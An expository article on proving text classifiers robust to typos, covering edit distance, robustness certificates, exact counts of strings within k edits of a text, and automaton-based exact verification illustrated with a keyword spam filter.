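# How many strings lie within a few edits of a text, and what this means for proving text classifiers robust

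## Edit distance and what a robustness certificate claims

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or praise and complaint. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and very small changes to a text can change their answers. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from film reviews. A network correctly labelled "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but labelled it positive when "seen" was mistyped as "sern".

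Most typos are accidents, but a spammer has reason to search for ones that fool a classifier. Defences tested only against known attacks have a poor record. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that attackers beat six of the nine defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, months before the conference took place. A robustness certificate is stronger than such testing because it proves that no change within a stated limit alters the classifier's answer. For typos, the natural limit is a number of edits.

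### Strings, edits and neighbourhoods

The alphabet is a finite set of q characters, including spaces and punctuation. A string of length n is a sequence of n characters from the alphabet. An edit inserts, deletes, or substitutes one character. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965.

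Take "bright" and "sights". Writing one above the other, with gaps where needed, gives an alignment:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From** | b | r | i | g | h | t | – |
| **To** | – | s | i | g | h | t | s |
| **Edit** | delete | substitute | | | | | insert |

Three edits are enough and two are not, so the edit distance is 3. Both words have six letters, so a single edit would have to be a substitution, and two edits would have to be either two substitutions or a deletion and an insertion. One or two substitutions would leave at least four letters in place, but the words don't agree in any position. A deletion and an insertion would keep five of the original letters, but the words have only four in common.

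For longer strings, a computer finds the distance by applying one rule repeatedly. If the first characters of the two strings match, the rule drops both without counting an edit. If they differ, it tries each of the three edits there, counts one edit, and keeps whichever option gives the smallest total. When one string runs out, it adds the number of characters left in the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses this rule as its definition of the distance.

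Hamming distance is a simpler measure that counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The strings "bright" and "sights" have Hamming distance 6, twice their edit distance, because the letters "ight" appear in both but are shifted by one place. The edit distance between strings of equal length is never larger than the Hamming distance, since substituting the letter at each differing position turns one string into the other.

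Image classifiers do not need edit distance, because an image is a fixed grid of numbers and a change can be measured by how far the numbers move. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that such measures do not apply directly to text. Huang and colleagues give the reasons in *RS-Del*: adding 0.07 to a symbol means nothing, and comparing strings position by position leaves out those that are even slightly misaligned.

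The neighbourhood, or ball, of radius k around a string x of length n is the set of all strings within edit distance k of x. It contains x itself and strings of every length from n − k to n + k (or from zero, if k exceeds n). *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to study what language models have memorised. There, allowing two substitutions in a 50-token passage produced more than a trillion sequences.

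When all three edits are allowed, the neighbourhood relation is symmetric, so if x′ is in the neighbourhood of x, then x is in the neighbourhood of x′. This matters because a defender sees only the text that arrives, which may already have been altered, and wants to know whether the original would have received the same answer. The symmetry fails for an adversary who can only delete or only insert, as *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the adversary can only delete, the defender has to check insertions into the received text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) calls this reversed neighbourhood the inverse ball.

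### The condition to prove

The networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify represent each character of a text as a vector of q numbers, all zero except for a 1 in that character's place. Multiplying by a table of learned weights turns this into a vector of 150 numbers, the character's embedding. At each position in the text, a convolution combines the embeddings of five or ten neighbouring characters, depending on the dataset, into a vector of 100 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. The network adds these vectors up over all positions, which leaves 100 numbers however long the text is. A last set of weights turns them into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

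Write f_c(x) for the score of class c on text x, let y be the right class, and let d be the edit distance. The classifier is robust at x with edit budget k if

$$f_y(x') - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every string } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le k.$$

The left-hand side is the margin, the lead of the right class over its closest rival. Proving robustness therefore means proving that the smallest margin in the neighbourhood is positive. A text's certified radius is the largest k for which a method can prove this. The condition does not depend on meaning. For example, "a bold film" and "a cold film" are one edit apart, so a classifier that is robust at k = 1 must put both in the same class.

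Many papers leave the right class out of the formula and require only that the answer stay the same throughout the neighbourhood. This stability is easy to achieve, since a classifier that gives every text the same answer is robust for every k. A certified radius therefore means little unless the classifier's accuracy is reported too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a classifier close to this extreme on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. One setting that heavily penalised sensitivity to edits during training gave 56.2% accuracy on unaltered text and 55.7% certified accuracy. Always naming the same class would also have scored 55.7%.

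### Exact and incomplete verification

The neighbourhood is finite, so in principle we can always check robustness exactly by running the classifier on every string in it. If every margin is positive, this proves the classifier robust on that neighbourhood. Otherwise, the search finds a string that changes the answer. The formal terms come from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024).

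That paper defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Exact verification is both sound and complete.

An incomplete verifier is sound, but it may fail to certify a text that is robust. *NLP Verification* (2024) says that a complete verifier returns true or false, while an incomplete one returns true or unknown. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that a complete verifier computes the smallest margin exactly, while an incomplete one computes only a lower bound on it. If the smallest margin is 0.4, a method that computes a lower bound of 0.1 certifies the text, but a looser method that computes −0.2 does not. A missing certificate is therefore no evidence of a weakness. People accept this limitation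 because complete verifiers can be slow. De Palma notes that, in the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Certificates that hold with stated confidence

A deterministic certificate is a proof, so its conclusion is never wrong if the computation is correct. Other certificates have a small, known chance of error. The main kind for edit distance comes from randomized deletion, the method of *RS-Del*, which classifies many copies of a text with random pieces deleted and takes the majority answer. The exact size of the majority would give a provable radius, but a text of n characters has 2ⁿ possible sets of deletions, far too many to classify every resulting text. Huang and colleagues therefore draw a sample, compute a lower confidence limit for the majority, and derive the radius from that limit. If the limit is too low, the method abstains.

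*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 1,000 copies for the answer and 4,000 for the radius, at 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that an unlucky sample produces too large a radius, not the share of strings in the neighbourhood that may change the answer. When the sample is not misleading, the certificate covers every string in the neighbourhood, but it applies to the majority vote and not to the underlying network alone. Error probabilities vary between papers, and *NLP Verification* gives 0.01% as a typical value.

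Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee further to gain speed. Their guarantee holds on average over future inputs, so that at most a chosen share of them will be certified even though an alteration has flipped the answer. On ImageNet, a large image collection, with the share set at 5%, this cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network per image to one, but the proportion of images certified fell from 70% to 56%. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if a method certifies half of them, one in ten of its certificates could be wrong. We also can't conclude anything from the guarantee about a particular text.

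### Bracketing an unknown accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right on every string in their neighbourhoods. It is the number one would like to know, and usually nobody can compute it. Two other numbers enclose it. Verified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and a given method certifies. Every such input is robust, so verified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is the share still classified correctly after a given attack, meaning a program that searches the neighbourhood for a string that changes the answer. A robust input survives any attack that stays within the budget, so robust accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy:

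$$\text{verified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{adversarial accuracy}.$$

With a statistical certificate, the left-hand inequality holds only with the stated confidence.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report all three for AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic. One of their classifiers had 74.80% accuracy on unaltered text. For k = 1 they could test every string, and robust accuracy was 62.07%. The Charmer attack gave an estimate of 62.20%, while their own certification method gave 38.80%. For k = 2 the exhaustive check ran out of time, so robust accuracy is known only to lie between 13.93% and 46.47%. On a fake-news dataset the range for k = 2 was much narrower, 75.33% to 79.33%, although that test used only 50 articles.

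The upper bound on robust accuracy is too high when the attack misses damaging edits. In their 2019 experiments with film reviews, Huang and colleagues trained a character-level network against an attack called HotFlip, allowing up to three typos, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The network's accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip. Checking every permitted combination of typos lowered it to 25.8%, so HotFlip had missed damaging typos in almost half the test sentences.

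### What counts as one edit

Published radii use different units. Edit distance works for sequences of anything, and authors have applied it to characters, words and bytes.

| Work | Unit | Changes covered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | character | all three edits | 13.93% verified accuracy at radius 2, news topics |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | character | substitution by an adjacent key | 73.1% robust accuracy at radius 3, film reviews |
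| Huang and colleagues, *CERT-ED* | word | all three edits | median radius 2 on news topics, 8 on longer news articles |
| Huang and colleagues, *RS-Del* | byte | all three edits | 91% verified accuracy at radius 128, malware detection |

The rows of the table count edits in different units, so the 128 in the last row is not 64 times as strong as the 2 in the first. Changing "cafe" to "café" is one word edit and one character edit, but two byte edits, because the common encoding UTF-8 stores "é" in two bytes. Replacing "good" with "dreadful" is one word edit and seven character edits.

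A typo can also change how a word splits into tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared five families of tokenizer, the programs that do the splitting. At the same noise level, character noise disturbed the token sequence 6.2 to 9.8 times as much as word noise. Because the comparison fixes the noise level and not the number of edits, it doesn't provide a way to convert between character edits and word edits.

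The kind of distance matters as much as the unit. *CluCERT* (2025) defines its radius by Hamming distance, the number of substituted tokens. Such a guarantee does not cover a text with even one inserted word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues count the strings that each certificate covers instead of comparing Hamming radii with edit-distance radii.

For character edits, the AG-News results give an exact answer at one edit, but at two they already leave a range more than 32 points wide. Which edit budgets can anyone certify, and what sets the limit?

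## Proofs about counting: how many strings lie within k edits

Running a classifier on every string within k edits of a text takes one run per string. The number of strings depends on k, the text's length n and the alphabet size q, and to a smaller extent on the text itself. For a text of 100 characters that uses only lower-case letters and spaces (q = 27), there are about 5,300 strings within one edit, 14 million within two, 25 billion within three and 33 trillion within four.

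### One kind of edit at a time

Suppose that an adversary can only substitute. To get a string that differs from the original in exactly i places, the adversary chooses the places and writes one of the q − 1 other characters in each. There are $\binom{n}{i}$ ways to choose i places out of n, so the number of strings within k substitutions is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(q-1)^i.$$

The sum never counts a string twice, because comparing a string with the original shows which positions changed. For the 100-character text, it gives 2,601 strings within one substitution and about 3.3 million within two. It also explains the more than a trillion sequences in the memorisation study by Cooper and colleagues. A 50-token passage has 1,225 pairs of positions, and each pair allows (q − 1)² replacements, so the total passes a trillion once the vocabulary has about 28,600 tokens.

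Insertions are harder to count, because different insertions can produce the same string. Adding an "o" to "book" before, between or after the two that are already there gives "boook" each time. Levenshtein nevertheless found a simple formula for the number of different strings that exactly t insertions can produce, which Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, give as

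$$\sum_{i=0}^{t}\binom{n+t}{i}(q-1)^i.$$

This formula does not depend on which letters the original contains. We can see why by reading a string of length n + t from left to right, looking for the letters of the original in order. At each position, one character is a hit and the other q − 1 are misses. After finding the last letter, we look for an "a" at every remaining position, so each position still has one hit and q − 1 misses. The string can be made by adding t characters to the original exactly when it has at most t misses. Counting the ways to choose the positions of the misses and a wrong character for each gives the formula.

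The number of different strings that deletions can produce does depend on the text. A run is a maximal block of one repeated character, so "book" has three runs: b, oo and k. Deleting either "o" gives "bok", because the result depends only on how many characters each run loses. One deletion can therefore produce exactly r different strings, where r is the number of runs. Xi, Sun and Ge (2025) start from this fact in *On the Fixed-Length-Burst Levenshtein Ball with Unit Radius*.

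For two or more deletions, r no longer settles the matter. Both "cat" and "dad" have three runs, but two deletions can turn "cat" into three different letters and "dad" into only two. Levenshtein proved that the number of strings after t deletions lies between

$$\binom{r-t+1}{t}\quad\text{and}\quad\binom{r+t-1}{t}.$$

The upper bound counts the ways to distribute t deletions among r runs. The lower bound counts the ways to choose t non-adjacent runs, since deleting one character from each gives a different string for every choice. In a 100-character text with 97 runs, two deletions produce between 4,560 and 4,753 strings. Hirschberg and Regnier later improved the lower bound, though only by one string for two deletions. They also showed that deletions produce the most strings when the text cycles through the whole alphabet in a fixed order.

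### The exact count for one edit

A single deletion shortens the text, a single insertion lengthens it and a substitution leaves its length alone. The three sets of strings cannot overlap, so for k = 1 their sizes simply add up, together with the original text:

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{original}}+\underbrace{n(q-1)}_{\text{substitutions}}+\underbrace{(n+1)(q-1)+1}_{\text{insertions}}+\underbrace{r}_{\text{deletions}}=2n(q-1)+q+1+r.$$

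We can check the formula by hand on the string "a", which has n = 1 and r = 1, so the formula gives 3q. The strings within one edit of "a" are the empty string, the q strings of one character, and the two-character strings that contain an "a". There are 2q − 1 of these two-character strings, because q start with "a", q end with "a", and "aa" does both. The total is 1 + q + 2q − 1 = 3q, which matches the formula.

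For the 100-character text, the formula gives 5,228 + r. The number of runs, r, ranges from 1 to 100, so the neighbourhood has between 5,229 and 5,328 strings. Substitutions contribute 2,600 of these and insertions 2,627, while deletions make up less than 2%. Runs matter more when the alphabet is small. For a 100-letter DNA sequence, where q = 4, the count is 605 + r, and deletions make up as much as 14% of it.

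### Why counting edits overcounts strings

With a larger budget, one could count the possible sequences of edits, or edit scripts, instead of the strings they lead to. A string of length ℓ allows q(ℓ + 1) insertions, (q − 1)ℓ substitutions and ℓ deletions, which makes 2qℓ + q possible next steps. *Explicit Edit Codes via Multicoloring* (2026) turns this into a proof that the neighbourhood of any text has at most

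$$(k+1)\,\bigl(2q(n+k+1)\bigr)^k$$

strings. For a fixed alphabet and budget, the neighbourhood therefore cannot grow faster than the k-th power of the text's length. As a figure for a particular text, though, the bound is far too high. It gives 93 million for the 100-character text at k = 2, where the true number is at most 14.2 million.

Some of the excess comes from different single edits that give the same string. With an alphabet of 27 characters, the word "book" has 243 one-step scripts, but they produce only 238 different strings. Four of the five duplicates are insertions (there are three ways to reach "boook", for example), and the fifth is a deletion, because removing either "o" gives "bok".

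The order of the edits matters far more. Two different scripts turn "cold" into "golf", one by way of "gold" and the other by way of "colf". Bilardi and Schimd (2024), in *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance*, make this precise with alignments, such as the one between "bright" and "sights". If no character is edited more than once, the k edits in an alignment can happen in any of k! orders, all giving the same string, so four edits give 24 scripts for one string.

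Two edits can also produce a string that is only one edit away. Deleting the "a" from "cat" and inserting a "u" in its place gives "cut", which is one substitution away from "cat".

### An estimate for small budgets

Dividing by the number of orders gives a much better figure. Suppose that k is small and n is large, so that in most cases the edits fall far apart and do not interfere with each other. Each edit then has about n(q − 1) substitutions to choose from, about n(q − 1) insertions with different results, and about n deletions if few neighbouring letters are the same. That is (2q − 1)n options per edit, so k edits make ((2q − 1)n)^k ordered sequences. Since each set of edits appears in k! orders, the number of strings is roughly

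$$\frac{\bigl((2q-1)\,n\bigr)^k}{k!}.$$

This is an estimate, not a bound. It works badly for very short strings. For the string "a", with a 27-character alphabet and one edit, it gives 53 instead of 81. For the 100-character text, (2q − 1)n is 5,300, and the formula gives 14.0 million strings for two edits, 24.8 billion for three and 32.9 trillion for four.

We can test these numbers against limits that hold for every text of 100 characters. For an upper limit, carry out the deletions first, then the substitutions, then the insertions, and multiply the largest possible number of results at each step. Write S(m, j) for the number of strings within j substitutions of a string of length m. Adding up over every number i of deletions and l of insertions that the budget allows gives

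$$\sum_{i+l\le k}\binom{n}{i}\,S(n-i,\;k-i-l)\,S(n-i+l,\;l).$$

This sum covers every string in the neighbourhood at least once, so it cannot be too low.

Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues (2020), in *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods*, proved that among all strings of a given length, those that repeat a single letter have the fewest strings within k edits, for any alphabet and any k. Dufresne had posed this as a conjecture at a 2019 workshop. *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (2025) treats the related problem in which the number of edits of each kind is fixed. It describes exactly which strings surround a text that repeats one letter, and membership depends only on a string's length and how many of its letters differ from the repeated one.

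It follows that a string at least as long as the original lies within k edits of "aaa…a" if at most k of its letters are not "a" and it is at most k letters longer. A string that is j letters shorter can have at most k − j foreign letters. The smallest neighbourhood therefore has

$$\sum_{m=n}^{n+k}S(m,k)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}S(n-j,\;k-j)$$

strings. For n = 100 and q = 27 the results are:

| k | Smallest possible | Estimate | Upper limit |
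|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,229 | 5,300 | 5,328 |
| 2 | 10.3 million | 14.0 million | 14.2 million |
| 3 | 11.9 billion | 24.8 billion | 25.2 billion |
| 4 | 9.7 trillion | 32.9 trillion | 33.5 trillion |

For up to four edits, the estimate is never more than about 2% too low, but for a text of one repeated letter it can be more than three times too high. This is because different edits to a repetitive text can produce the same string. In a string of a's, for example, substituting a "b" and inserting a "c" can give the same result as inserting the "b" and substituting the "c". In ordinary text, an insertion visibly shifts the letters after it by one place, which distinguishes it from a substitution. English rarely has the same letter twice in a row, so the neighbourhood sizes of ordinary texts are near the top of the range.

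### How length and alphabet drive the growth

The estimate depends on n and q only through the product (2q − 1)n. In the table below, the first four rows vary the length and the last two vary the alphabet. Printable ASCII is the 95 characters on an American keyboard, including the space. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, had 172,808 characters as of version 18.0 (Unicode Consortium, 2026).

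| Alphabet | q | n | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and space | 27 | 50 | 2.7 × 10³ | 3.5 × 10⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹² |
| Letters and space | 27 | 100 | 5.3 × 10³ | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| Letters and space | 27 | 200 | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Letters and space | 27 | 1,000 | 5.3 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
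| Printable ASCII | 95 | 100 | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Unicode 18.0 | 172,808 | 100 | 3.5 × 10⁷ | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |

Doubling the text's length doubles the number of strings within one edit and multiplies the number within four edits by 16. Going from k − 1 edits to k multiplies the count by about (2q − 1)n/k. For the 100-character text, that is a factor of about 2,650 for the second edit and 1,325 for the fourth. One edit with all of Unicode available leads to more strings than two edits over 27 characters. Unicode 18.0 added 13,007 characters, which raised the Unicode count for four edits by 37%.

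Restricting the adversary's edits reduces the count. If only substitutions are allowed, the 100-character text has 1.8 trillion strings within four edits, about a twentieth of the number when all edits are allowed. Limiting which letters can replace each other reduces the count much more. If every typo must hit a neighbouring key, as in the 2019 experiments by Huang and colleagues, and each key has four neighbours, three typos in 100 characters give about 10 million strings, compared with 2.8 billion for unrestricted substitutions.

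Even the largest of these neighbourhoods is a tiny part of the space of possible strings. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters over a 27-letter alphabet, and most of them are far from any given text. Bilardi and Schimd estimated the typical distance by sampling pairs of random strings. For long strings over a 32-character alphabet, the average edit distance is between 87% and 90% of their length, with 99.9% confidence.

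### A proved bound for a smaller set

In *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, Chauve and Zhang (2025) proved that ((2q − 1)n)^k/k! is an upper bound for a smaller set of strings, the condensed neighbourhood. This set leaves out any string that begins with a shorter string from the full neighbourhood. Within one edit of "cat", for example, it keeps "ca" and "cut" but drops "cats" and "cat" itself, because both begin with "ca".

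The definition comes from searching. BLAST, a widely used program for comparing biological sequences, looks for places in a long sequence that nearly match a short word. Wherever "cats" occurs, "ca" occurs too, so a program that searches for "ca" doesn't also need to search for "cats". A robustness check can't skip "cats" this way, because a classifier can put "ca" and "cats" in different classes.

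The bound is false for the full neighbourhood. At k = 1 the bound is (2q − 1)n, and the exact count minus the bound is q + 1 + r − n, which can be positive. A 100-character text with 97 runs has 5,325 strings within one edit, 25 more than the bound allows. The condensed set is much smaller than the full neighbourhood. Chauve and Zhang give an exact formula for its size when the text is one repeated letter. For 100 a's, the condensed set has 2,575 strings at k = 1, compared with 5,229 in the full neighbourhood. At k = 2 the condensed set has 3.3 million strings and the full neighbourhood has 10.3 million.

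For each string in the set, their proof picks the alignment that matches letters as far to the left as possible. An inserted character can then never equal the next letter to be matched, because the alignment would have matched that character instead. This leaves q − 1 choices for each insertion, for the same reason as in Levenshtein's insertion formula. Counting these alignments gives a sharper but more complicated bound, and Chauve and Zhang then show that the simple formula is always at least as large as this bound. This settled a conjecture that Chauve, Mishna and Paquet-Nadeau published in 2021.

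For strings of ten characters over a two-letter alphabet, the sharper bound is 387 at k = 2, compared with 450 for the simple bound. At k = 5 they are 73,968 and 202,500. By k = 9 they have reached 2.8 million and 54 million, though nine edits can produce strings of at most 19 characters, and only 1,048,575 strings over this alphabet are that short. Whether strings of one repeated letter also have the smallest condensed neighbourhoods is an open question.

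### Strings of unchanged length

Coding theorists have looked most closely at strings of the same length as the original. Their interest comes from storing data in DNA, where errors insert, delete and substitute letters. They often use the fixed-length Levenshtein distance, which is t if turning one string into the other takes t deletions and t insertions. The distance between "the" and "teh" is one, because moving the "h" takes one deletion and one insertion. A radius of one in their papers therefore corresponds to a budget of two edits here.

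For radius one there is an exact formula, which Sala and Dolecek derived and Bar-Lev and colleagues built on:

$$r\,\bigl(n(q-1)-1\bigr)+2-\sum_i\frac{(s_i-1)(s_i-2)}{2}.$$

The numbers s_i are the lengths of the alternating segments, the longest stretches in which two letters alternate. In "banana" these are "ba" and "anana". The sum corrects for changes that one can make in two ways. For example, one can turn "ana" into "nan" by deleting the first letter and adding an "n" at the end, or by deleting the last letter and adding an "n" at the front. For "banana", which has six runs, the formula gives 932 − 6 = 926 strings.

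Bar-Lev and colleagues used it to find the smallest and largest sets. For texts of n = 100 characters over an alphabet of q = 27 letters, the smallest set has 2,601 strings and belongs to texts of one repeated letter. When the alphabet has three or more letters, the largest set has n²(q − 1) − n + 2 strings, here 259,902, and belongs to texts in which any three consecutive letters are all different. The average over all texts is about (q − 1)²n²/q, here about 250,000. Wang and Wang proved in *On the size distribution of Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022) that a random text is very unlikely to have a count far from this average. He and Ye later proved a similar result for two deletions and two insertions.

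The largest of these sets is 100 times the size of the smallest, but this makes little difference to the size of the whole neighbourhood. At k = 2, a deletion paired with an insertion accounts for at most 260,000 of some 14 million strings. Most of the rest come from substitutions and insertions, which allow many more choices of character.

Exact formulas soon become unwieldy. *On the size of error ball in DNA storage channels* (2024) uses five formulas to count the strings that one deletion and up to two substitutions can produce, depending on whether the text has one, two, three, four, or at least five runs. These formulas do not cover every string that is one character shorter and within three edits, because two deletions and an insertion can also produce such strings. Bar-Lev and colleagues write that little is known about the case of an arbitrary radius, even when the only edits are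 insertions and deletions. Three years later, Xi and colleagues described the case of more than one deletion and insertion as largely uninvestigated.

### Counting exactly without a formula

Even without a formula, the number can be computed for any text and any k using an algorithm from Touzet (2016), *On the Levenshtein Automaton and the Size of the Neighbourhood*. Its running time grows only linearly with the length of the text. The algorithm uses an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. A Levenshtein automaton accepts exactly the strings within k edits of a given text.

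For the text "a" and one edit, four accepting states are enough:

| State | How the machine gets there | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | it has read nothing | 1 |
| A | from Start, by reading "a" | 1 |
| B | from Start, by reading any other character | q − 1 |
| C | from A, by reading any character, or from B, by reading "a" | q + (q − 1) |

All other moves lead to a rejecting state. The numbers in the last column add up to 3q, which matches the count by hand. The count for C comes from the counts for A and B, without a list of the strings. In the same way, an algorithm can work through the automaton of a long text and count trillions of strings in groups.

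This works only if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each string follows a single path. Otherwise the algorithm would count some strings more than once, as happens with edit scripts. Schulz and Mihov showed in *Fast String Correction with Levenshtein-Automata* how to build a deterministic automaton for any fixed k in time proportional to the length of the text.

The automaton stays small because it tracks only a few prefixes of the original text at a time. After reading some characters, it stores which prefixes are within k edits of them and how many edits each one takes. A prefix can qualify only if its length differs by at most k from the number of characters read, so there are never more than 2k + 1 candidates, however long the text is. For each candidate, the automaton stores either a number from 0 to k or a marker that the prefix is more than k edits away. At k = 1, this allows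 at most 3³ = 27 combinations at each position. At k = 4, the limit is 6⁹, about 10 million, although most of these combinations never occur. A large alphabet adds almost no work, because all characters that do not appear near the current position in the original lead to the same state. The algorithm can process them once as a group and multiply by the number of characters in it.

An automaton built for one text still grows with that text, and *Universal Levenshtein Automata* (2021) notes that a long word needs a large one in memory. Touzet's method avoids this with a universal automaton, which depends only on k. In place of each character, it reads a row of yes-or-no marks showing which nearby letters of the original that character matches. *Wordborhood*, a program from levenshtein-exploration, counts neighbourhoods this way. It can build the universal automaton once for each k, or load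 it from a file, and then use it for any word.

An algorithm can count the strings by tracking only the number of paths into each state. To verify a classifier the same way, it would also have to find the lowest margin at the end of those paths. Whether it can do this without following each path separately depends on how the classifier computes its scores.

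## Proofs about complexity: when a huge neighbourhood can still be checked

Some classifiers, such as a filter that looks for one keyword, are so simple that a computer can check all 25 billion strings within three edits of a 100-character text in about 100,000 steps. If we can only run a classifier and see its answers, an exact proof takes one run for every string. If the classifier is a neural network with known weights, its structure can help, but no known exact method is fast for every network.

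### The neighbourhood as a grid

Counting strings required a deterministic Levenshtein automaton, because otherwise the algorithm would have counted some strings twice. A verifier only has to check whether any string is misclassified. Finding the same string twice does no harm, so a simpler, nondeterministic automaton is enough.

Each of its states is a pair (i, e), where i is the number of characters of the original text that the automaton has dealt with, and e is the number of edits it has used. It starts at (0, 0) and can make four moves, as long as e never exceeds k:

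| Move | Character read | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Match | the next character of the original | (i + 1, e) |
| Substitution | any character | (i + 1, e + 1) |
| Insertion | any character | (i, e + 1) |
| Deletion | none | (i + 1, e + 1) |

The automaton accepts a string if some sequence of moves reads the whole string and ends with i = n. For the original "cat" and the string "ct", it matches "c", deletes "a" and matches "t", passing through (1, 0) and (2, 1) and ending at (3, 1).

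Since i runs from 0 to n and e from 0 to k, there are (n + 1)(k + 1) states. *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018) uses the same set in its construction. For a 100-character text and three edits, 404 states describe the whole neighbourhood. Allowing a fourth edit adds 101 states but multiplies the number of strings by more than 1,300.

As in the deterministic automaton, only a few prefixes of the original need tracking at any one time, at most 2e + 1 for each number of edits e. Summing over e from 0 to k gives (k + 1)² states, the figure in *Approximate String Matching using a Bidirectional Index* (2013), or 16 states for three edits.

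### Running two automata side by side

Suppose the classifier is also a finite automaton, a deterministic one with m states. Each state belongs to a class, and the classifier outputs the class of the state in which it finishes. We can run it alongside the Levenshtein automaton, with both reading the same characters. A combined state (i, e, s) then records the position (i, e) in the grid and the classifier's current state s.

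The verifier begins at the combined starting state, follows every possible move and records each combined state it visits. If it reaches a state where i = n and s belongs to the wrong class, the characters read along the way form a string within k edits that changes the answer. If it runs out of new states first, no such string exists. One of these two outcomes must occur, so the verification is exact.

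The search is fast because the rest of a run depends only on the combined state, so the verifier continues from each state only once, however many beginnings lead to it. There are at most (n + 1)(k + 1)m combined states, with at most 2q + 2 moves from each. The work therefore grows linearly with the edit budget, while the number of strings grows exponentially.

Schulz and Mihov devised this parallel walk to correct spelling. They used an automaton that accepts the words of a dictionary in place of a classifier, so the walk found every dictionary word within k edits of a misspelling. A faster variant, which simulates the Levenshtein automaton instead of building it, searched a German dictionary of six million entries in 1.3 to 2.5 milliseconds per word. The search library Apache Lucene implements their algorithm.

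We can also find the certified radius without choosing k in advance. *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton* (2009) defines the distance from a string to an automaton as the fewest edits that turn the string into one the automaton accepts. If the automaton accepts exactly the strings the classifier gets wrong, the certified radius is this distance minus one.

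### A keyword filter, worked through

For example, a filter that marks a message as spam if it contains "free" needs five states, numbered 0 to 4 for how many letters of "free" it has just seen in a row. After an "f" it is in state 1, after "fr" in state 2, and so on. A wrong letter sends it back to state 0, or to state 1 if that letter is an "f". Once it reaches state 4, it stays there and marks the message as spam.

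The message "get free cash" has 13 characters. With a budget of one edit, there are 14 × 2 × 5 = 140 combined states. The search soon finds a path to a wrong answer:

| Step | Characters dealt with | Edits used | Filter state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match "get fre" | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Delete the second "e" of "free" | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Match " cash" | 13 | 1 | 0 |

The path spells "get fre cash", which the filter lets through, so the certified radius of this message is 0.

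The message "free cash free" contains the keyword twice. It has 14 characters, which gives 150 combined states for one edit. To keep the filter out of state 4 during the first "free", a path must use its only edit there. It must then match the remaining characters, so the second "free" is unaltered and takes the filter to state 4. The search ends without finding a wrong answer, which proves that the filter classifies all 768 strings in the neighbourhood as spam.

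With two edits, a path can spell "fre cash fre", so the certified radius is exactly 1. At this budget, the search has 225 combined states to examine, while the neighbourhood contains more than 200,000 strings.

The check works the same way for legitimate messages, except that state 4 is now the wrong answer. The filter passes "a tall tree", but one substitution turns this into "a tall free", so the certified radius is 0 again.

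### Where the method stops being practical

A single search can also cover a family of texts. Suppose an automaton with t states describes every message that follows a template. If we replace the position i in the grid with a state of this automaton, we get a nondeterministic machine with t(k + 1) states that accepts all strings within k edits of at least one such message. The search does not need a deterministic machine, which can be exponentially larger, as Ng, Rappaport and Salomaa (2016) point out in *State Complexity of Prefix Distance*.

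The size of the classifier is a more serious obstacle. A recurrent neural network reads a text one character at a time, updating a fixed list of D numbers after each one. If the computer stores each number in b bits, the network is a finite automaton with 2^(bD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) observe in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. For 100 numbers of 16 bits each, this is more than 10⁴⁸¹ states.

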